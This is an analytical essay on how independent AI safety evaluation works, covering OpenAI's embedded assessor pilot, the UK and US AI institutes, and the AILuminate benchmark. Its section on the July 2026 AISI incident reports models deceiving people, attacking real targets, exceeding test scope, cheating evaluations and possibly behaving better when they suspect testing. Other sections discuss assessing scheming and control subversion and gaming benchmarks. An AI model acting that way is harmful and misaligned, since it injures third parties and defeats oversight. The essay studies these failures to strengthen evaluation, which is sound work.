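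OpenAI provides the computing, devices and workspace. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is one of the best terms in the agreement. When Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through METR's assessment, the public learned of it because METR chose to mention it. Because Transluce has committed in advance, readers will be able to ask questions if its list of refusals is missing.

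Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". An embedded assessor spends most of its time looking at non-public information, so this category could cover almost any evidence. Transluce can dispute a redaction, but it expects that redactions could limit the evidence it publishes. It can tell readers if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

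The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could mislead readers more than a redaction would. Suppose Transluce checks one of OpenAI's tests for deception against transcripts that its own staff have read. The test catches 40 of 50 deceptive answers from a released model, but only 10 of 50 from an internal-only model. Transluce can publish the first result but not the second. Every sentence in its report would be true, but readers would still think the test works well, when it misses most deceptive answers from a model that OpenAI's staff may already be using. Transluce might want to warn readers about the difference, but a warning clear enough to be useful could itself count as a result about the internal model.

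OpenAI has a fair reason to keep these results secret, since a rival could learn about an unannounced product. That reason mostly disappears once the product is public. A rule that delayed the results until the model's release, or for a fixed period if OpenAI never released it, would protect the secret almost as well and lose much less information.

### The safety committee

The unredacted findings, including those about internal-only models, go to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. In the example above, the committee would see both percentages. This is better than showing the full report only to management, because the committee can review a decision to release a model and the board can reverse it.

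The same committee hears appeals. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or a redaction, Transluce first raises the dispute with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and the committee and, if that is not enough, approach the committee directly. An evaluator with a normal contract would have to accept the company's decision, complain in public or sue.

The committee's independence depends on who sits on it. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes it as an independent oversight committee of the board under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of OpenAI, objects that nine of the 11 directors of the nonprofit, the Foundation, also sit on the board of the business. Those nine have duties to both the charitable mission and investors, which would conflict if a finding delayed a profitable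 launch.

The two exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Having Kolter as chair therefore makes the appeal route more credible than the figures for the whole board suggest. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, so he would have his own conflict of interest in a dispute involving METR, one of the four assessors. The committee also belongs to the organisation under review. An outside arbitrator would be more independent, but would probably be slower and would need permission to see the same secrets.

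### What employees may tell an assessor

Apollo can publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it as an official statement or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was down for two weeks in August. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, and could also check the monitoring records if it has access to them. If OpenAI declines and Apollo doesn't have access to the records, Apollo can report only that it asked for an attestation and did not receive it. Readers might never learn that the attestation concerned a monitor, or that the outage lasted two weeks.

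There is a good case for some rule of this kind, because employees misremember things, repeat rumours and speak about projects they only half know. Attestation also makes the company answerable for the statement, as does an assurance checklist of the kind METR has used. But Apollo's rule can also remove evidence, whereas a checklist only adds it, and OpenAI has the strongest motive to refuse attestation when a statement is both true and embarrassing. Apollo could instead publish unconfirmed statements, clearly labelled, with OpenAI's denial beside them.

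Apollo's contact with employees is also restricted. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They can ask to speak to more people. But under this rule an employee cannot raise a concern privately, because OpenAI learns of the contact before the assessors hear the concern.

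Employees had a recent reason to be careful. By early October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, accusing them of breaking its confidentiality rules by sharing information with METR. Koch (2026), who helps whistleblowers at AI companies speak out, sides with the dismissed staff in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* and treats the dismissals as evidence that letting these companies regulate themselves is dangerous.

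Both accounts could be partly right. An employer can reasonably object when staff pass on secrets, and METR is an outside organisation, even if its intentions are good. However, METR is not a competitor, and it had signed a non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI for its evaluation in June, so information is less likely to spread from METR than from a journalist. Whether the dismissals were fair depends largely on what the three passed on and whether they had tried a permitted route first.

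In either case, remaining staff who see a problem will probably hesitate to tell an assessor, even an approved one, because they know that three colleagues lost their jobs over contact with METR. OpenAI could counter this by promising in writing not to punish anyone for speaking in good faith to an embedded assessor about safety. The promise would need to cover conversations that reveal confidential information, since nearly every useful conversation will.

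### Conflicts of interest and the bid for Goodfire

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A hypothetical case from Bak-Coleman shows why a programme needs both. During an evaluation, the tested company offers the evaluator a job at four times his salary, plus shares worth as much as those he once gave up. He worries that he will lose the job if his report is harsh. Disclosure would tell readers about the offer, but he would still be tempted to soften the report. If he had to wait a year after the report to start, the offer would be worth less to him, and the company would have more time to change its mind. A wait of a month or two would make little difference, because people often take that long between jobs anyway.

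A rule on job moves should also cover informal talks, since these can influence an assessor well before a written offer arrives. Someone other than OpenAI should enforce the rule, because OpenAI screens Transluce's staff for conflicts but would also be making the job offer.

Goodfire has the most complicated ties of the four. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable in another way. Refusing that much money is some evidence that Goodfire's leaders want to stay independent. But OpenAI could try again, and Goodfire's shareholders now know that it might one day pay a great deal for their shares. A harsh public report on OpenAI could make a purchase less likely.

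Anthropic's investment in Goodfire in April 2025 creates a conflict of interest in the opposite direction. If Anthropic still has its stake, one of Goodfire's owners would benefit commercially from bad news about OpenAI. The two ties don't necessarily cancel out, because they could affect different people differently, and a reader can't tell which was stronger when Goodfire decided how to word a finding. Goodfire should disclose in each report the size of Anthropic's stake and the state of any talks with OpenAI.

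Goodfire's task makes these ties less harmful. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI researchers, who will use them to find faults in training runs and improve safety. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the work is mostly supplementation, since Goodfire provides expertise more than it checks OpenAI's claims. It is normal for a contractor to have ties to its client, but they would be a problem if OpenAI later cited Goodfire's presence as proof that an independent organisation had approved its models.

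Apollo has a milder conflict. It has worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, and it will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert control. If it finds the training sound, it may partly be approving methods it helped to refine. Its earlier role was mainly to look for weaknesses, so the conflict is less serious than if it were reviewing its own design. The joint work also gave Apollo knowledge of OpenAI's models that few outsiders have.

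### The September pledge

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic had just made a similar commitment, and the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed many people in the field. The programme OpenAI announced two months later is much narrower than he had promised.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can tell outsiders what they are missing. An assessor who reads a Slack channel about a failed test may likewise learn of a problem that appears in no official document.

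Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers also find the conditions unacceptable. He himself is glad that credible organisations are doing valuable work that OpenAI allowed voluntarily, but says that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, which Anthropic also signed. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

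Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside safety experts, replied that assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. Altman did not promise a pilot, though starting with one is sensible, particularly after the security incidents of 2026. Anthropic, by contrast, offered METR far broader access within five weeks of its own pledge.

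The argument sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI understood Apollo's whole remit to be "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while the two sides were still talking.

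OpenAI's announcement had listed four claims for Apollo to assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert control.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect it.

If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could say something about the first claim for one model, but little about the second or fourth. It could say nothing about the third, because training records contain no evidence of what models did once employees were using them. In a memo, Nightingale similarly called the access insufficient to assess the claims.

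In its announcement, OpenAI promised access to "selected" models and training checkpoints for a first stage, so it can argue that it always meant to begin small. But it also listed monitoring systems and flagged behaviour, and it referred to models in the plural, both public and unreleased. Access to one part of one model's training does not fit that description. Chen's reference to "initial access" suggests that more may follow, and the talks were continuing on 5 December. However, Apollo has only four months, and it will lose some of that time if the access comes late.

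EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead after securing the right to explain the pilot's limits in public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. Meinke's post is the first real test of the right, and it worked in the sense that the public found out about the dispute within three weeks. Chen's reaction shows that an assessor that criticises its access in public may annoy the people about to decide whether to increase it.

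### OpenAI's rules for its own reviewers

In May 2026, OpenAI also published a playbook for third-party evaluations of its models. In it, OpenAI asks evaluators to run a baseline, a standard run used for comparison, in the harness of Codex, its coding agent.

The technical case for this is strong. A model trained with particular tools and formats may do badly in an unfamiliar harness for reasons unrelated to its ability. Suppose a model completes 20 of 100 hacking tasks in an outsider's own harness but 45 in Codex. A report with only the first figure would make the model look much less dangerous than it is. In the 2025 exchange, Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in a set-up that may have put them at a similar disadvantage. A shared baseline also helps readers compare results from evaluators who otherwise use different tools.

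On tests of dangerous abilities, the request even goes against OpenAI's narrow interest, because a better harness tends to produce a more worrying score.

Testing models in Codex makes an evaluation less independent because OpenAI writes Codex and can change it between evaluations. OpenAI can also train its models in Codex, so they may behave unusually well there and less well in the other harnesses that customers build. A test for misbehaviour that runs only in Codex would miss that difference. In a comparison between companies, a Codex baseline could also make OpenAI's models look better if the evaluator did not run a rival's model in the harness that works best for it.

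Evaluators can keep most of the benefit by running the Codex baseline, repeating the test in their own harness, and publishing both scores with the exact version of each harness. If the scores differ widely, as in the example of 20 and 45, the reader needs to know why. The request would threaten independence if OpenAI made the Codex result a condition of access or insisted that evaluators lead with it.

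The principles of September 2026 go further by covering what assessors should examine and when they may publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for assessment and seven principles for how to do the work. The principles document, which Ahmad wrote, builds on safety claims, which are specific assertions about a model that can be tested with evidence. A safety case combines these claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately, and it must state its assumptions and the remaining risk.

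OpenAI wants several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases. Some of the questions it suggests are demanding, such as whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case and whether training rewards deception or getting around restrictions. It also wants assessors to test its safeguards with grey-box access, and to test agents in realistic conditions that include access controls and other security measures.

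Reviewing claims makes an assessment more precise, since both sides know what would prove a claim wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published eight days later, proposes a similar design. The weakness is that the company writes the claims, so an assessor who checks each one in turn could give OpenAI a favorable report without mentioning a risk that no claim covers. OpenAI says that access should let assessors "identify risks we may have missed". To do that, they need some time and access that isn't reserved for checking particular claims, as METR has within its training run.

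OpenAI's principles would give companies time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it, and the November programme also has "responsible disclosure periods". Security researchers have long worked this way. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser usually tells the maker and waits, often for 90 days, before publishing it, because criminals could exploit the flaw before it is fixed. Publishing a new jailbreak before the company can fix it carries the same risk.

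It applies less well to many things embedded assessors will find. If Transluce discovers that a test for deception misses most deceptive answers, criminals gain little from reading about it. A delay would mainly help OpenAI, which could fix the test and present the fault as a past problem. OpenAI could also release a model during the delay, and customers would choose it without knowing that the test behind its safety claims was weak. A fair rule would allow delay only where publication would help an attacker, set a maximum length, and end the delay early if the company decides to release the affected model.

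Raila said there are no standards for embedded evaluations, which was true only in the sense that none bind OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months earlier, and Apollo had published its principles in September. OpenAI could have adopted either as a starting point or explained where it disagreed. OpenAI's own rules are the only ones assessors now have to accept to gain access.

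## The UK AI Security Institute as a government tester

AISI tests AI models for the British government with taxpayers' money. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026). A developer that dislikes one of its reports has no contract with AISI to cancel, unlike the developer that supplied half the income of the fictional Tern Labs.

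UK AISI argued in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they have no conflicts of interest and can choose which risks to examine. It added that a state body can draw on national security expertise. It also thought the science of evaluation was too young to certify any model as safe.

AISI is only partly free of conflicts of interest. It depends on AI companies for models and experienced staff, and it answers to a department that wants the same companies to invest in Britain.

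### Access by agreement

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it relies on agreements. Its *Updates on AISI's work* describes the collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. AISI signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft to evaluate high-risk capabilities and test safeguards.

These arrangements give AISI much better access than an ordinary customer has. Developers let it test unreleased models and switch off the filters that block hacking requests. But companies choose which models to submit. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, and people in Britain feared that only the US government would review advanced models in future. Anthropic did not end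 AISI's access permanently, and on 2 December the institute published results from a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026).

Companies also decide how long AISI has to test a model. AISI's 2024 plan allowed one to two weeks for standard tests that include manual work, and several weeks for the most thorough tests. AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so by its own timetable it could have done little beyond quick automated tests.

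### Staff, ministers and investment

UK AISI's technical staff includes senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, such as its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both. The institute could hardly do its job without such people, but AI companies pay much more than the civil service, so some testers may hope to move to one. British rules let the government impose a waiting period on officials who leave for certain jobs, which is more than AEF-1 requires. AISI could go further by disclosing in each report any recent ties between its testers and the company being tested.

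The institute also has ties to AI companies at the political level. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister in 2023, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025 and said he would give the pay to charity. AISI's parent department has signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI about using AI in public services. The July 2025 agreement with OpenAI also covers possible investment in British data centres.

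The minister responsible for AISI also welcomes investment from AI developers. These interests could conflict if, for example, AISI found a serious fault in a model a week before its developer was due to announce a £1 billion data centre. No statute protects AISI from a minister who tries to soften a test result, though there is no public sign that any minister has ever done so.

AISI also leads a grant programme, the Alignment Project, that takes a little company money. Anthropic was an early backer, and the programme had £27 million by February 2026. The grants pay outside researchers, not AISI's testers, so the conflict of interest is small and disclosure would resolve it.

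### Who sees the results

Developers generally see AISI's results early, since a test before release is meant to help them fix faults. In 2024 AISI said that part of its role was to be a "constructive partner" to developers. The detailed terms on publication are not public, so AISI's past publications are the best evidence of what it may publish.

AISI has become more open about its test results. It did not name the models in its first results, in May 2024. Its November 2025 report on tests for misalignment named three Anthropic models, including an early version of Opus 4.5 that AISI had tested before release. In September 2026 it published a result unfavourable to OpenAI. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assigned task more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. AISI had run these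 simulations before the model's release.

AISI does not publish a report on every model it tests, so its silence about a model is hard to interpret. The model may have done well, AISI may have run out of time, or the company may have objected. A public list of the models AISI requested, received and tested would help readers tell these apart, and it could leave out unannounced models until their release.

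### The American centre

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, which belongs to the Department of Commerce. In April 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it agreed with its British counterpart to test models jointly, share access and exchange staff. That August it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

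CAISI also depends on voluntary access, and its political position is more awkward. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. The Commerce Department renamed the institute that June and gave it the additional job of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. That job gives CAISI a reason to find American models safe and foreign ones inferior.

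In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. British involvement makes the finding more credible, because Britain has less at stake than the United States in the competition between American and Chinese AI companies. That month AISI also separately estimated that two other Chinese models were only four to seven months behind the leaders, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025, a less favorable result for the American companies.

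### The incident of July 2026

AISI's next important report was about its own testing. AISI had run seven models on two cyber ranges, for a total of 122 runs. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, a model acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

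AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI published its account on 4 August and admitted several faults of its own:

- It had deliberately left the internet open so that the models could download tools, without saying how they could use it.
- Nobody had set up monitoring to watch the runs as they happened.
- Some task instructions were wrong, and made the intended solution look forbidden.
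- AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

This is more candid than many organisations would be a week after an accident. But AISI also wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and described the test as a controlled evaluation. The test was not well controlled, because it reached strangers on the internet, and general network security, not the evaluation itself, caught the problem. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies".

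Anthropic first responded that AISI had tested the model under "deliberately permissive conditions" (CNN, 2026). In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), it added that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about evaluating AI agents safely. Both points were fair, but neither addressed why the model had deceived people.

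### Two investigations by the parties involved

On 23 October, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), and Anthropic published a separate analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two.

| | AISI's report | Anthropic's report |
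|---|---|---|
| Stake in the outcome | AISI designed and ran the test | Anthropic built the model |
| Evidence | The worst transcript, replays of it with altered information, and 100 simulated scenarios | The worst transcript and eight other runs |
| View of the conduct | Reasoning biased towards finishing the task | "A severe form of dishonesty", about as serious as an earlier Mythos 5 incident |
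| Responsibility | Mainly examines the model, but says test environments must also contain models that misbehave | Examines the model, and notes that AISI had enabled internet access and the usual safeguards were off |
| Why newer Claude models did better | Better alignment or greater awareness of being tested; AISI can't tell which | Better alignment training may have contributed |

Each organisation had a reason to stress the other's part in the incident, so the most persuasive statements are those that made the organisation issuing them look bad, as in the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's harsh description of its own model and AISI's August list of lapses therefore both deserve a lot of weight.

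AISI's evidence against the model is strong. During a long task, a model writes a summary of its work from time to time and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulator without internet access. With all 16 clarifications, it still attacked in all 25 samples. When they asked the model directly instead, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So a mistaken belief that the maintainer was fictional can't fully explain the attack.

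The researchers call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model favoured whatever conclusion let it continue. For instance, it argued that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a settings file for Claude, though many human programmers have one too.

The same experiment also bears on AISI's responsibility. When the researchers added a section telling the model not to attack, the attacks fell from 25 in 25 samples to 3 in 25. They were right to find it concerning that any remained. But an investigator with no stake might have put more emphasis on the 22 samples without an attack, because AISI's original instructions contained no clear limit on using the internet. The sample is small (the true attack rate with the added section could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%), and a prohibition in a summary is not the same as one in the original instructions. Even so, the result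 suggests that a plain prohibition would have prevented much of this conduct.

The larger set of simulations makes it unlikely that one badly designed test was the whole cause. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 did so in 1% or less.

The two organisations disagree about those low scores. Anthropic attributes them to better training, an explanation in which it has a commercial interest. AISI is more cautious because the newer Claude models suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, while Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. AISI's caution seems right, as the same doubt applied to Apollo's results for GPT-5.5, but AISI lacked the information about training that might have settled the question.

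The two reports were also not fully independent. The groups shared and discussed findings, and a few researchers at each organisation could read the unredacted transcripts. This probably reduced factual errors, but the groups may also have picked up each other's assumptions. AISI used Anthropic's Opus 5, one of the models under test, to run the simulations and classify the models' answers. It did this with its own version of a tool that Anthropic researchers had helped to create. Anthropic's use of Claude as a grader raised similar doubts in 2025. AISI could answer such doubts by having people or another company's model check a sample.

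### Incidents at OpenAI's testing partners

OpenAI (2026) published its own account of incidents at two outside testers on 4 August. One was AISI, which told OpenAI about the problem on 3 August, six days after discovering it and one day before the public announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a login token that another company's model had left in public, and had made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. The second attempt did not work.

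The other tester was the security firm Irregular, which notified OpenAI on 29 July. Irregular had meant to keep its hacking exercises off the internet and told the models they had no connection, but a configuration error gave them one. In one exercise, the name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, and an OpenAI model broke into the real site. It also found and used credentials to operate the site.

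Irregular investigated its own error. It found no effect beyond the affected site's data, though its audit was still running when OpenAI published. It also began writing a paper, with OpenAI's participation, on how to contain such tests. Irregular probably understands the fault better than anyone, but it sells security testing to AI companies and could lose business if it found that it had been careless.

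On 30 July, Anthropic reported a similar problem. Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during evaluations with Irregular. In one case, 15 real systems downloaded a malicious package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. According to Forkast, Anthropic at first called this closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure. But Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's later analysis found Mythos 5's reasoning biased towards treating its targets as simulated, which placed more of the fault with the model and less with the testing set-up.

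In its account, OpenAI said that test configurations and controls had "combined with the advancing capabilities" of its models. This is probably accurate, but OpenAI didn't say who should have acted differently. It promised to review how it handles outside tests, including internet access, monitoring, and when testers must report an incident. Since OpenAI approves the terms for these tests, the review should cover its own decisions as much as its partners' mistakes.

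### What an uninvolved investigator could add

An evaluator has good reason to play down failures of its own test environment. If the environment gets most of the blame for an incident, companies may hesitate to hand over models with the safeguards off, and the victims may demand compensation. A private evaluator could lose contracts, while AISI could lose access or political support. If the model gets most of the blame, the incident instead shows that outside testing is necessary. The developer is a poor check on this because it wants to protect its model and may also want to keep working with the evaluator.

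Anthropic's search for further incidents shows how outside review can help even before it starts. The company first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, and that staff noticed the omission in August while assembling files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic might never have found if it had not agreed to share its records. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

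By August, AISI had also scanned about 40,000 of its own old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. An outsider could repeat that search and look for transcripts it left out.

The decisions made before the test are just as important. On 21 July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed its own security incident the same day. Forkast reports that Anthropic paused all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July. The misconduct in AISI's test, in which the model had internet access, began on 25 July. An investigator could ask who at AISI approved that access, whether anyone reconsidered it that week, and whether Anthropic had told AISI about the pause. Emails and interviews would answer these questions better than any experiment on the model.

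Training is the other gap. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reason their way towards finishing a task, but call their evidence indirect. Anthropic has the records to test this, but it has an interest in the answer. A commentator in the University of Surrey's *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions* calls for independent scrutiny of training practice, which would address this problem directly.

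AISI said in August that it intended to ask METR for an independent review, and by October it was sharing transcripts and other access. METR is less involved than AISI or Anthropic, but it works inside Anthropic and accepts free tokens from Anthropic and OpenAI. It also tests models itself, so it may sympathise with another evaluator's mistakes. AI testing has no equivalent of Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, a permanent body that investigates crashes so that neither the airline nor the manufacturer has to lead the inquiry.

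METR has an initial eight weeks for its separate investigation of the incidents at Anthropic's evaluation partner, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic also lets its employees share confidential information with METR. AISI should offer METR at least as much, including the records of AISI's own decisions. With only the transcripts, METR could judge how Mythos 5 behaved but not whether AISI should have run the test that way.

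## AILuminate, a benchmark built by companies and outsiders together

Testers who run a benchmark have less room for judgement than AISI or METR, because most of the judgement goes into writing the questions and the scoring rule. Some of the people who wrote AILuminate, a benchmark that grades how well chatbots avoid harmful answers, work for companies that sell chatbots.

MLCommons, the consortium behind AILuminate, is an American nonprofit that grew out of a project to measure how fast computers run AI. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0 of the benchmark, which MLCommons launched in December 2024 with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean nonprofit. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), the working group included researchers from Stanford, Columbia and TU Eindhoven, people from civil society, and engineers from Google,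 Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Intel and Qualcomm.

### Who pays and who votes

Dues from more than 125 members fund MLCommons. Its *Get Involved* gives the membership terms as of 2025, shortly before a planned increase in dues.

| Member | Yearly dues | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Company with 500 or more staff | $90,000 | Yes |
| Company with 10 to 499 staff | $18,000 | Yes |
| University faculty member | None | Yes |
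| Large nonprofit or government body | $90,000 | No |
| Small nonprofit or government body | $18,000 | No |
| Individual | None | No |

Charities and governments cannot vote, though they probably have the most reason to want a strict test. A civil liberties group with 20 employees would pay as much as a start-up of the same size and still get no vote. Academics balance the companies to some extent, and the board includes academics as well as people from small and large companies. Outsiders can at least see who joins, because MLCommons reports membership changes to the US Justice Department, which publishes notices in the Federal Register (2025).

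Votes matter less for AILuminate than they appear to in the table, because its working group makes design decisions by consensus and anyone can join, including non-members. Consensus stops companies from outvoting their critics, but it also lets a company delay a rule it dislikes. Companies can also pay staff to attend every meeting, which few charities can afford. Of the three chairs at launch, one worked at Google and two at universities.

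Membership could also give some companies an advantage over others. MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for the first round of grades because they attracted the most public interest. The paper by Ghosh and colleagues has authors from Google and Meta but none from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the test could favour insiders even if it were strict for the industry as a whole. Sponsors could also choose to have their models included, and a sponsor that expected a bad grade presumably would not do so.

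In MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the consortium replies that its directors have a legal duty to its mission, that the process is open, and that outside suppliers write the prompts. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat'". That claim is hard to accept, since companies can advertise their grades and MLCommons works hard to prevent cheating.

### Choosing the hazards and buying the prompts

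The working group settled on 12 kinds of harmful content. Five concern physical harm, such as violent crime, self-harm and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Five concern non-physical harm, such as hate, defamation and breaches of privacy. The last two, sexual content and specialised advice, matter only in some products. A written standard explains what a chatbot may and may not say in each category.

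At this step, a company would benefit from leaving out a hazard that its models handle badly, or from defining its usual answers as acceptable. The rule on specialised advice is lenient in this way. A chatbot may give medical, legal or financial advice if it adds a disclaimer, and raters must ignore whether the advice is correct, so a wrong dose with a disclaimer passes. There is an innocent explanation, since checking accuracy would take doctors and lawyers a lot of time, but the rule is also very easy for companies to satisfy.

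The main safeguard is that the standard is public, so critics can see what it omits. Version 1.0, for example, omitted social bias, which a separate group was still studying. But Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that MLCommons held no public comment period, so critics outside the working group had no formal chance to object beforehand.

MLCommons then bought the prompts. It considered more than 25 organisations, six of which submitted full proposals. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals, and a seventh managed the process without scoring. The three winners wrote roughly equal numbers of prompts. Half of the prompts are written as if by a user who asks for something harmful outright, and half as if by someone who knows a little about safeguards and offers an excuse.

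A supplier might have AI developers as clients, or resell them the same prompts. It might also write prompts with a model that later takes the test, which could give that model an advantage. Using three suppliers limits the influence of any one of them. MLCommons also owns the prompts, bars suppliers from licensing the prompts to others, and requires suppliers to state whether they used a language model. Its own checks covered only a small share of the prompts. Fifteen volunteers each judged the realism of 30 to 50 prompts, so they saw at most 750 across four languages, while the English sets alone contain 24,000.

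### The practice set and the hidden set

MLCommons divides the prompts at random into two sets of 12,000. Developers can use the practice set to find faults in their models. MLCommons keeps the official set secret and uses it for the published grades. The principle is the same as in Google's in-house assurance tests, except that an outside organisation keeps the prompts.

A developer that wants a good grade could train its model on the practice prompts. Suppose each set has only 200 prompts, and MLCommons's comparison system gives harmful answers to 20 in each.

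| Harmful answers | Practice set | Hidden set |
|---|---|---|
| Model before tuning | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Model after tuning on the practice set | 4 of 200 (2%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |
| Grade after tuning | Very Good | Good |

The practice score improved by 8 points and the hidden score by 2. So about three-quarters of the practice improvement came from learning particular prompts, and at most a quarter would help with requests the model had not seen. With so few prompts, even the 2-point improvement could be luck. The 6-point gap between the two final scores is probably not luck, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. With 12,000 prompts in each set, a 1-point gap would be about as unlikely to arise by chance.

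A gap between practice and hidden scores does not prove that anyone cheated, because practice prompts can also get into training data by accident. The gap disappears if the hidden prompts leak, since the model would then do well on both sets. MLCommons therefore keeps some prompts in reserve and can rotate them into the official set to see whether scores drop. Developers receive a grade report but no record of the prompts their model failed.

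The hidden prompts are most exposed during testing. If a chatbot runs on its developer's servers, the prompts have to be sent there, and the developer could record them. MLCommons asks developers not to, and can ban those that break its rules. At launch, its licence prohibited training on the practice set, but MLCommons had no signed agreements with developers prohibiting this. The encrypted pilot with Google DeepMind, in which MLCommons takes part, addresses the risk of developers recording the hidden prompts. A hidden set is useful only if it stays secret from the companies being tested, as the dispute over the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath also showed.

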